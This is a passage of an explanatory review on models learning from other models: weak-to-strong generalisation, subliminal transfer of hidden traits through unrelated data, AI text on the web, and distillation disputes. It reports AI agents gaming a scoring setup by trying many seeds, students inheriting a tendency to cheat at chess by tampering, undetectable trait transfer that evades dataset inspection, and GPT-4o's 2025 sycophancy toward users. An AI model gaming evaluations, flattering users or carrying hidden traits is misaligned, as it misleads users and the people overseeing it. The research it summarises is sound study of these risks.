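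The proof assumes that a single adjustment to the teacher is right for both sets of questions. This assumption is plausible for arithmetic, where the rules do not change, but less so for a hospital whose new patients have different diseases. If it holds only approximately, the bound on the remaining error grows with the length of the answers. Hu and colleagues have not yet tested the method on language models.

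### Strong students of weak teachers

In weak-to-strong generalisation, the student is the more capable model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied it at OpenAI as an analogy for a future in which people must supervise models more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the larger model on correct labels. Their measure of success is

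performance gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (strong model with correct labels − weak teacher)

If the teacher scores 60 percent, the student 75 and the strong model trained on correct labels 90, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the strong model. A recovery of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher.

Students almost always beat their teachers, but by very different amounts.

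| Task | Gap recovered with plain fine-tuning | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | More than 20 percent, and often over 50 percent for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own predictions |
| Chess puzzles | From almost none to over 40 percent, depending on the models | Training through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | About 10 percent | Extra training on unlabelled data from the task |

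The poor result on preferences matters because RLHF depends on predicting them. On the language datasets, the confidence method raised the recovered share from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent when the gap between teacher and student was widest. It sometimes made results worse when the gap was small, perhaps because a student that is only slightly better than its teacher is less likely to be right when the two disagree.

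Burns and colleagues argue that a strong student can correct its teacher because pretraining has already taught it much of what the task requires, so the weak labels mainly indicate which task to do. Students still copy some of their teachers' mistakes. A student that got everything right would agree with a 70 percent accurate teacher 70 percent of the time, but the plainly fine-tuned students often had agreement rates higher than their teachers' accuracy. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn them.

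The student copied its teacher more as training went on. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. On the language datasets, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that moment required correct labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against training too long on weak labels, and finds that the student's results depend on how accurate and well calibrated the teacher is.

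The most accurate teacher is not always the best choice. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves this for students that learn linearly. It describes two cases in which the weak teachers have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The difference depends on whether the student can represent the teachers' largest errors. If fine film grain that a student cannot detect distorts a teacher's severity scores, the student will filter out much of the distortion. But it can easily learn an equally large error that depends on the patient's age. Developers generally cannot tell from unlabelled data which teacher is better for a given student, so they need some correct labels.

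A developer can choose among one teacher's labels instead of choosing among teachers. *Trust Functions* (2026) proposes using a model's internal activity to predict which weak labels are right, and warns that confident mistakes can be especially damaging when the data change.

The highest recovered share among these studies came from an automated search for better methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, the student was one with 4 billion, and the task was to predict which chat answers people prefer. Two researchers who spent seven days tuning earlier methods had recovered at most 23 percent of the gap. The agents recovered 97 percent in five days, for about $18,000.

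The agents could not see the correct labels, but they could have unlimited predictions scored against them. The student's training therefore used only weak supervision, while the search for a method also used the correct labels indirectly, through the scores. Some agents exploited the scoring, for example by trying many random seeds and keeping the one that scored best. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming, so it is unlikely that the whole gain came from exploiting the scoring. Another method worked on mathematics but failed on programming, where the student's own initial predictions were much poorer.

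One of the agents' methods, which recovered 78 percent of the gap, extends the idea behind Dawid and Skene's estimates of annotators' errors. It collects the strong model's own judgement of each example in several ways, estimates when the weak teacher is likely to be wrong, and combines the two models' judgements into a new label. The student trains on these labels, and its predictions then help revise them. When Wen and colleagues tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production data, it improved the result by only 0.5 points, which could have been chance. They found that the model's initial preferences between answers were too weak to correct the labels, and suspect that a better way of eliciting them would have helped.

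## Experiments on traits that pass to a student through unrelated data

Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in 2025 that a student can acquire a trait from a teacher's answers even when they are unrelated to that trait, and called this *subliminal learning*. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that students in that work trained only on numbers written by a teacher that loved owls, then named owls as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Someone who reads a teacher's answers before training can, in principle, find the mistakes in them, but would not find a trait passed on this way.

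### The standard experiment

Most later studies use much the same design:

1. Researchers give a teacher a system prompt, an instruction that precedes the conversation, telling it that it loves owls.
2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers. In an example from Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, an owl-loving Gemma model continued 817, 53, 29, 751, 372 with 43, 19, 582, 291, 857.
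3. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers.
4. The student, a fresh copy of the same model without the system prompt, trains on 10,000 or more of the remaining lists.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal in about 50 different ways.

The experiments also include a control student trained on numbers from a teacher with no added preference, because training on any list of numbers can shift a model's answers.

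*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that a student of an owl-loving teacher might acquire only the concept of owls, not the liking for them. Some results suggest that students acquire more than a habit of saying the animal's name. In small models tested in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), the probability of the teacher's animal rose by 29 to 47 points on prompts about favourite animals, but by only about 2 points on prompts such as "The capital of France is". *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that students of a cat-loving teacher never name cats as their least favourite animal.

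### Which traits pass

Gisler and colleagues replaced the numbers with ordinary prose. Teachers told to love a particular animal paraphrased 1,000 sentences on other subjects, such as how microscopes work. One model rejected paraphrases that changed the meaning, and a filter removed words linked to the animal. A second model's check gave a different result for only about 2 percent of the accepted paraphrases. Students of a teacher told to love dolphins still named dolphins 19.1 points more often than students of a neutral teacher did. The effect was 11.1 points for eagles, but only 2.6 for elephants and 2.1 for wolves. The 3.6-point effect for owls could have been chance.

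Students picked up the preference even from sentences that contradicted it. When the dolphin-loving teacher faithfully restated insults about dolphins, its students' preference for dolphins rose by 18.1 points. The same insults restated by a neutral teacher produced no significant change, so frequent mentions of dolphins do not explain the result. The researchers read the paraphrases that the second model had flagged and found only seven that softened or reversed an insult to dolphins. However, they did not have people check the accuracy of the paraphrases in general, so both models could have missed slight changes of tone.

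In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested more complex traits. Their teachers had learned a skill, a conditional habit, or a tendency to cheat at chess by tampering with the game.

| Teacher's trait | Student's training data | Student's result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts letters accurately | Answers to general instructions | 59.8% correct | 27.3% before training |
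| Predicts the outputs of a small random network | Word lists and general answers | 38% of variation explained | 27% for the best linear formula |
| Answers in French after a woman's name | Number lists | French in 23.5% of cases | 0% after a man's name |
| Cheats at chess | Number lists | Tries to cheat in 58.3% of games | 10.9% before training |

The random network is the most surprising case, because the student could not have seen it in pretraining. The teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn it. The student learned it only when trained on soft labels, which are the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each position. A student trained only on the words the teacher chose learned to answer in the right format, with four whole numbers, but its answers explained none of the variation in the network's outputs. For letter counting, training on the chosen words was enough.

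Other biases can transfer weakly. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* tested whether a preference for one answer letter in multiple-choice questions would transfer. It did in seven of eight models, but the shift ranged from under 0.2 points to about 10.

### The pull of shared weights

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the weights that teacher and student have in common. Suppose a teacher differs from the student's starting weights by a small change *d*. On any input, this alters the teacher's output by about *Jd*, where *J* records how sensitive the output is to each weight. If the student takes one small step of gradient descent towards the teacher's outputs, with squared error as the loss, its weights change by *s*, and

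d · s = η × average of |Jd|² ≥ 0

where η is a positive number that sets the size of the step. The left side measures how far the student moves in the direction of the teacher's change. It can't be negative, whatever the inputs are about. A student with other starting weights has a different *J*, so this guarantee no longer applies.

Suppose, for illustration, that one weight affects both how much a model likes owls and, by an accident of training, how often it writes 87. A teacher with a higher value for that weight writes 87 slightly more often. A copy of the same model can imitate this by raising the same weight, which also makes it like owls more. An unrelated model might have to change weights that have nothing to do with owls to write 87 more often. The formula does not give the size of this side effect, and it applies more directly to a teacher with altered weights than to one with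 only a different prompt.

Hadley and Gultepe tested whether accidental connections of this kind carry the trait. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. The effect on preferences became 1.9 times as large in a Gemma model and 1.3 times in a Llama model, whereas noise should have weakened a signal that depended on meaningful associations, such as cats and their nine lives. This is good evidence for accidental connections, although Hadley and Gultepe tried only one way of adding noise and generally tested only eight animals.

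### A few tokens carry most of the signal

Two teachers with different favourite animals choose the same next token at most positions in a list of numbers. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, call the tokens where the teachers differ *divergence tokens* and found that they make up about 5 to 18 percent of the data. Students that learned only from these tokens still acquired the preference, while those that learned only from the other tokens acquired little or none of it. In the study of answer letters, leaving out divergence tokens cut the bias in one Qwen model to a quarter, which was within the range of chance.

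Schrodi and colleagues also found that the trait still passed when the teacher always wrote its most likely token. This ruled out the simpler explanation that the trait passes because random sampling gradually reveals the teacher's full probabilities.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, examined how such small clues add up. They scored each answer by how much higher its log-probability was under the biased system prompt than under neutral ones. For answers that the biased teacher writes, the average score equals an average KL divergence between its distribution and the neutral ones, so it can't be negative. But a single answer's score hardly predicted how far one training step on that answer would move the student towards the trait, with correlations of 0.05 to 0.27. When they sorted the answers into ten groups by score and trained a student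 on each group for 200 steps, the correlation was 0.77 to 0.85. Some increase is expected, because averaging over a group removes much of the noise. The result still explains why no single list has to look suspicious.

### One direction in the model's activity

Blank and colleagues studied how a model represents the trait internally. At each layer, a language model represents its input as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers measured how a prompt about loving cats changed these numbers on average. They could add this average change, called a *steering vector*, to the activations of a model without the prompt, or remove it from those of a model with the prompt.

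Adding the vector to an unprompted teacher was enough to make its number lists pass on the preference, and removing it from a prompted teacher eliminated nearly all of the effect. Training also shifted the student's own activations in a similar direction, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the acquired preference. The vector also helped predict which animal preferences would transfer. Adding it did not make a Qwen model name raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and the model's students did not acquire preferences for those animals.

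Hadley and Gultepe found this pattern only when they had used a steering vector to create the teacher's preference. Students of prompted teachers showed an equally strong preference for cats, but the change in their activations did not match the vector. Blank and colleagues ran their main tests on a Qwen model and a newer Gemma model, so a single direction may describe some models better than others. A single direction also describes skills less well than preferences. Dubiński and colleagues found a vector that predicted the random network's outputs as accurately as their student did on familiar inputs, but on unfamiliar inputs the vector explained 11 percent of the variation and the student explained 29 percent.

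If training moves a student in a general direction, it should also affect related preferences. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) measured how much the log-probability of each of 30 possible answers rose when the teacher favoured one of them. In 678 of 900 cases, another answer rose more than the one the teacher favoured. For example, a teacher that favoured emerald raised green more than emerald. Testing the student only for emerald would have underestimated what it had learned.

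### How much history teacher and student must share

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with independent starting weights, which suggested that teacher and student must begin as the same model. In October 2026, Tang and colleagues tested this by varying what the two had in common. They mostly used versions of Pythia-160M, a small language model, that differed in their random starting weights, the order of their pretraining data, or both. They found that some published versions had the same starting weights when they were supposed to differ, so they trained new ones. They also used OLMo models with one billion parameters, some trained on different collections of text.

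These models only continue text, so the researchers fine-tuned each teacher to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with one animal. The teacher then generated number lists, and students trained on 10,000 of them. The researchers measured the probability that a student assigned to the teacher's animal on 50 new sentences of the same kind.

The strength of transfer depended heavily on training settings, so Tang and colleagues trained more than 70,000 students with many combinations of settings. For each pair of models and each student recipe, they also trained a control student on numbers that the teacher's model had generated before it acquired a preference. They then counted the students that gave the animal a higher probability than every control for the same pair and animal did, including controls trained with other recipes. With 30 controls, a student would do this by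 chance about once in 31 attempts.

To check the count, the researchers randomly chose which student in each same-recipe group to call the control, recounted the successes, and repeated this 20,000 times. In every row of the table, the real data had more successes than any random relabelling. The last column gives the median gain over the matched control for successful students only.

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among them, in points |
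|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia, different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same starting weights, different text | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo, different starting weights, same text | 48% | 3.4 |
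| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Teacher and student do not need to share starting weights, data order, training text, size or architecture, but a shared history makes the effect much stronger and more reliable. The medians for different models overstate the effect because they exclude the students that failed to beat every control, and these were the majority in all those rows. A gain of 0.8 points is large for an animal whose initial probability was around 1 percent, but it would change few answers. Some gains were much larger, including one of 61 points between two Pythia models that shared neither starting weights nor data order. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's ability to predict ordinary text.

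Pairs of Pythia models that shared starting weights but not data order gained about 7 points more on the dog preference, on average, than pairs that shared neither. In OLMo, sharing starting weights made no detectable difference between models trained on different text.

Tang and colleagues paired versions of Pythia-160M saved at different stages of pretraining. As a teacher, one saved at step 85,000 passed its preference to later versions more strongly than it acquired one as a student. Weak transfer from a model to its own copy therefore doesn't mean that the model's data is harmless to other models.

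Results differed under on-policy distillation, in which the student continued passages of ordinary text and a teacher with a preference for bears supplied probabilities for each next token. In the Pythia tests, the preference passed to every student, with no advantage for pairs of the same model. It also passed in 26 of 30 pairs of models that differed in size or family. However, the teacher's probabilities include one for the word "bear" even when the text never mentions bears. When the researchers kept only the teacher's ten most likely tokens and also removed animal names from the loss, transfer between copies of Pythia-160M fell sharply but did not vanish. Almost no transfer remained from Pythia-160M to a larger Pythia. Much of the transfer between different models was therefore ordinary imitation of visible probabilities.

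*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that transfer between models is also possible with text, when the teacher answers a broad range of questions. Gisler and colleagues caution that in one such study, the answers still contained associations with the trait after filtering.

### The dispute over number frequencies

According to Tang and colleagues, earlier work found that shuffling all of a teacher's numbers among its answers sharply reduced transfer in GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma models. Shuffling doesn't change how often each number appears, so the effect would have remained if an owl-loving teacher passed on its preference only by writing some numbers more often. The drop pointed to the order of the numbers or their relation to the prompt.

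Tang and colleagues got a different result in Pythia. They counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's answers, then built artificial lists by drawing every number independently at those frequencies. These lists kept 40 to 92 percent of the original transfer for four animals in three versions of Pythia-160M, but only 5 to 36 percent in four OLMo models. Transfer in Pythia also depended on which numbers had which frequencies. When the researchers gave the same set of frequencies to different numbers of equal length, transfer fell to near the control level in five of six tests.

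The Pythia teachers in these tests usually stopped after a single number, while the artificial lists contained about ten, so the lists gave students more draws from the same distribution. For the dog preference in the final Pythia-160M, lists of about ten numbers kept 62 percent of the transfer, compared with 29 percent for lists of one. Shuffling also changes little when answers are this short, but OLMo's teachers usually stopped after one number too, so length can't explain the whole disagreement. The earlier experiments used larger models that had been trained to follow instructions. Frequencies alone can evidently carry much of the signal in some models, but nobody has run the same test on both kinds of model.

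### A fragile effect

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute the effect to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common fine-tuning shortcut that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The addition's capacity depends on a setting called its rank. In a Qwen model, the preference for cats passed best at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64, while the preference for dolphins did not pass at any rank. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights.

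The title is an overstatement, because Tang and colleagues obtained transfer with full fine-tuning in Pythia-160M, though only with plain gradient descent and a carefully chosen step size. They saw none with AdamW, the more common optimiser. Results for Llama 3.1 also conflict. Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning in it, whereas Hadley and Gultepe's students named the target animal almost every time.

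The system prompt also affects how often a student shows the trait. One of Nief and colleagues' Qwen students named wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in 12.9 percent when they removed that prompt. The original model's rate was 8.9 percent.

Schrodi and colleagues found that rewording the prompts or mixing data from a Qwen and a Gemma teacher with the same preference usually suppressed the effect. This is compatible with the dolphin experiment, in which the biased teacher wrote the paraphrases and its instructions stayed the same in the student's training. A developer can't rely on paraphrasing to remove a trait from a dataset if the paraphrasing model has that trait.

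### What reading a dataset can miss

The faithful paraphrases are the clearest evidence that reading a dataset is not enough to tell whether it will pass on a trait, since each sentence can be accurate and harmless while the dataset as a whole still shifts the student. The effect also depends on which model is trained on the data. A list of numbers that makes one model favour owls may do nothing to another, so an inspector needs to know which model generated the data and which will be trained on it.

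Using a model to inspect the data does not reliably reveal the trait. Hadley and Gultepe report that in Cloud and colleagues' tests, models shown hundreds or thousands of examples could not identify it. In Hadley and Gultepe's own tests, the original model's activations on the number lists contained no sign of the trait either. The direction in which training would push those activations gave some indication of it, but only for teachers with an added steering vector, and only because the researchers already had a list of animals to compare it with. Number frequencies might expose some teachers if the inspector has unbiased output from the same model for comparison.

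Testing the student after training can catch traits that were missed when reading the training data, but a test may measure preference for emerald when the student's preference for green has increased, or use a system prompt under which the preference stays hidden. In the study of answer letters, one model acquired a clear internal representation of the bias but did not show the bias in its choices. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes a way to identify acquired traits from the change in a student's weights, without access to the training data. Liu and colleagues instead limited how far training could move a student along a direction associated with a trait, which cut malicious answers from 29.6 to 6.5 percent. Their method requires developers to know in advance which trait to look for.

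Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model produced each dataset and testing that model directly. But such tests may not show how much of a trait the model will pass on. Tang and colleagues trained teachers on documents that presented bears as the most beloved animal, and varied where in each document the claim appeared. Teachers trained with the claim at the beginning had about as strong a preference for bears as those trained with it at the end, but passed on much less of it to their students.

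## Evidence from released models, the open web and source tracing

In an experiment, researchers choose the teacher, so they know which model the student copied. Someone studying a released model sees only its behaviour and whatever its developer disclosed. If two released models resemble each other, one may have learned from the other, or both may have learned from the same web pages, many of which now contain text written by models.

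### What developers disclose

Developers have been fairly open about how they rewrite web pages. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens of rewritten web text, and the tests of prompts, generators and source pages that led to its design. *Recycling the Web* (2025) presents a way to turn low-quality pages into useful training text, which its developers intended as a supplement to natural text. The developers of Olmo 3 went further than disclosing their methods and released all their training data.

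Such disclosure was voluntary until August 2025, when the European Union's AI Act began to require a public summary of training content for new general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) has a section on synthetic data, where developers must state whether they trained the model on another model's outputs, including through distillation or AI feedback. If that other model is on the market, they must name it and link to its summary, if one exists. They need only describe models that are not on the market, including their own unreleased ones. The Commission's reason is partly commercial, since companies may want to know whether someone has used their model to train another.

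A completed summary would still not show how much a student learned from its teacher. Developers need not give the amount of synthetic data, only the total size of the training data in very broad ranges. The highest range for text is "more than 10 trillion tokens". They list publicly downloadable synthetic datasets in a different section, with other public datasets. They can also leave out models that they used only to "clean or enrich" data. The template gives labels and image descriptions as examples, but a developer might argue that this exception also covers some rewriting. For human labels, developers need only give a narrative description, without saying how many people labelled each item or how often they agreed.

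For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for published training-content summaries in January 2026. They found four, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, and none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. For transparency about synthetic and other data, three of the five documents scored 100 percent, Hugging Face's SmolLM3 summary scored 60 percent, and the Phi-4 document scored 9 percent. The Phi-4 score is striking because the model's developers had argued publicly for training on generated text, although Microsoft had not labelled the document as its legal summary. The scores measure how fully and clearly developers filled in the form, and outsiders can rarely check whether the answers are true.

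The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission first used its powers that month, when it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish a summary.

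### Generated text on the web

A developer can also train on another model's output without meaning to, by collecting web pages. To estimate how many pages contain such text, researchers use detectors, which are programs that look for statistical traces of machine writing. Detectors flag some human text and miss some generated text, so the share of pages they flag is not the share that models wrote. The correction is the formula for imperfect annotators in reverse:

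true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, applied a more elaborate version of this correction to 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They set their main detector, an open model from Pangram, to flag 1 percent of human writing in standard test texts. On pages archived before 2022, when language models wrote almost nothing on the web, it wrongly flagged 4.5 percent of English-only pages and 28.5 percent of pages that combined English with another language. It detected about 73 percent of fully generated texts in English and 36 percent in other languages.

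If this detector flagged 20 percent of a set of English-only pages, the corrected share would be about 23 percent, or 18 percent if the detector actually caught 90 percent of generated text. Visokay and colleagues therefore let the error rates vary with language, page length and type of site, and added a second detector, which works differently, for pages containing English. They estimate that 24 percent of all pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, with a 95 percent interval of 22.9 to 24.4. The share had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 in the two years before.

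Their 17 percent figure for pages without English is much less reliable than their 33 percent figure for English-only pages. They tested detection in other languages on text from 2023 models, and more than half of the non-English pages were in languages that none of their tests covered.

For the Pew Research Center, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, ran the same open detector on 490,000 English pages from the same archive, without correcting for the detector's errors. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, ran a commercial Pangram detector on a sample of newly published English-language websites from the Internet Archive.

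| Study | Pages | Share with AI-generated or AI-edited text |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English only, August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, dated after ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites, mid-2025 | 35% |

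Page age explains some of these differences, since new pages are more likely to contain generated text than old ones, most of which people wrote before ChatGPT existed. But the estimates of 10 and 33 percent both cover old and new English pages, one month apart. Pew Research Center found a false-alarm rate of around 1 percent in early crawls. Correcting for that rate and a detection rate of 73 percent would raise its estimate from 10 percent to only about 13, so undetected generated text explains little of the gap. The two teams also set their detectors' thresholds differently, and Visokay and colleagues counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text. Nobody has run both procedures on the same pages, so the share for English could plausibly be anywhere between a tenth and a third.

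The figures for recent pages also have weaknesses. Only 10 to 15 percent of the pages in the Pew sample carried a publication date, and those pages may not be typical. Dolezal and colleagues report that their detector made no mistakes on texts of more than 50 words, but they tested only 20 human and 20 generated texts in each length range, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 10 percent. The detector flagged almost no websites from before ChatGPT, which is better evidence that false alarms were rare.

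Dolezal and colleagues also found that AI-generated and AI-assisted sites were a third more similar to one another in meaning than other sites, and that their average score for positive sentiment was twice as high. Fifty people checked factual claims from the sites, and their verdicts showed no significant increase in the error rate as generated text spread. That comparison covered only 33 months, so it could have missed a modest increase.

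Training data taken from the web may be less than a quarter generated text, depending on which sites the developer uses. Visokay and colleagues put the share at 27.5 percent on the least connected sites, 11.6 percent on the most connected, and about 6 percent on .edu and .gov sites. A filter that favours established or educational sites would probably remove much of the generated text. Older pages written by people also remain in the archives, and in experiments with successive models, keeping the original data prevented most of the damage.

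### Crowd workers who use language models

Labels collected from people can also come from a model if annotators ask a chatbot for the answers. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise scientific abstracts. They estimated that 33 to 46 percent of the workers had used a language model, based on keystrokes and a classifier trained to recognise generated summaries. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) estimated about 30 percent for a summarisation task. Asking workers not to use models and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, roughly halved that rate.

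Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, observed the behaviour more directly. They obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers on Prolific, another platform, and matched them with records of 712,930 submissions. Although 68 percent of the workers had used ChatGPT for a submission at least once, only 1 percent of submissions involved it, and this rate did not rise over more than three years.

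The two sets of findings are compatible, since a chatbot can summarise a text in seconds but saves little effort on many other tasks. The 1 percent estimate is somewhat uncertain. A language model classified which conversations had helped with a submission, and its agreement with human judgements on 100 submissions had a kappa of 0.76. When the true rate is this low, a few false positives per thousand submissions would noticeably change the estimate. The researchers also could not see the workers' use of other AI services, which about three quarters of them used regularly, so the estimate may miss some AI use. However, everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly, which may have raised the figure.

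For someone who collects labels, the average rate of AI assistance matters less than who does the work, because five percent of the workers accounted for 64 percent of the AI-assisted submissions. In some datasets a few people write most of the examples, and one person wrote 24 percent of OpenBookQA, so a single heavy user of chatbots could supply a large part of the "human" data. Checks on written answers would miss many cases, because about half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers. Researchers approved 99.6 percent of assisted submissions for payment, including all 60 where the visible instructions had prohibited AI.

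### Signs of shared ancestry

Some released models give another company's name when users ask what they are. Wiggers (2024), in *Why DeepSeek's new AI model thinks it's ChatGPT*, reported a test in which DeepSeek-V3 identified itself as ChatGPT in five of eight answers. Training on ChatGPT's answers could well cause this, but so could training on web pages where people had posted their ChatGPT conversations, which were plentiful by late 2024. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) found confusion about identity in 7 of 27 models and, after comparing the models' outputs, attributed it to ordinary error, not copying. A correct name isn't evidence that a model was trained without another model's outputs, because developers can easily train a model to give the right name.

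Shared mistakes seem more informative, since there are many ways to be wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test results, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors, but large, accurate models from different companies also had highly correlated errors.

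Distillation could produce this pattern, but so could faulty tests or common training data that contain the same false claims. If the official answer to a question is wrong, two models that both answer correctly will appear to share a mistake, and this will happen more often with accurate models than with poor ones. Audits of MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam found many questions with wrong official answers. Agreement is a poor guide to distillation even when researchers know which model taught which, as Stanton and colleagues found with image models.

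Models also give similar answers to questions with no correct answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most answers compared time to a river, and most of the rest compared it to a weaver. The river is an old image in human writing, so any model trained on the web could have learned it there. Training on people's preferences might also push separate models towards the same safe, well-liked answers. A convincing case for distillation would need arbitrary habits that a suspected student shares with its teacher but not with other models trained on similar web pages at about the same time.

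### Allegations of distillation

Companies that accuse others of distilling their models rely mainly on account records rather than on similarities between the models' outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic called distillation a legitimate method that leading developers routinely apply to their own models, but objected to companies using Claude's outputs in breach of its terms.

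In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named the same three companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and described distillation as the core of these companies' AI development. Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba operation, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of another outlet's story. At the end of the month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, Ruberry reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

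The quantities are large enough to matter. Sixteen million exchanges, though divided among three companies, are about seven times the number of prompts used to fine-tune the reasoning version of Olmo 3. But account records can show at most that a company collected answers, not which ones it trained on or how much they improved its model. The accusers are also competitors of the accused, or agencies of a rival government. The agencies also made a dating error. They state that DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later.

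DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge. Gibney (2025), in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI model revealed in landmark paper*, reports that the company told reviewers that its R1 model had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that R1's base model was trained on web data, including whatever AI-generated text was there. Such text may well explain why a model calls itself ChatGPT, but it would not explain millions of exchanges through fraudulent accounts, if Anthropic's records are accurate. The Chinese government responded to the 2026 accusations by warning of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, according to Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

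In late October, EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) noted that none of the disclosures measured how much distillation had contributed to China's AI sector as a whole. This is hard to establish partly because a company can buy other people's conversations with a rival's model instead of querying it directly, a practice Martindale describes as difficult to block.

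The agencies also advised American companies that suspect distillation to subtly alter their models' answers to make them less useful as training data. A teacher model's errors could then be deliberate. An ordinary customer wrongly suspected of distillation would receive the same altered answers, with no indication that they had been altered.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Three days later, it began withdrawing the update because the model had become too agreeable. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

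In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in an update. It said these ratings are generally useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but can favour agreeable answers. It believed the update as a whole had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that the model's memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

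A simple calculation shows how a useful signal could do this. Suppose the main reward lowers a flattering answer's score by 0.3 compared with a frank one, while the user ratings raise it by 0.5. If the ratings have weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, the flattering answer gains

0.5w − 0.3(1 − w) = 0.8w − 0.3

Training still favours the frank answer when the ratings have a weight of 0.2. It favours the flattering answer when that weight is above 0.375, even though neither signal has changed.

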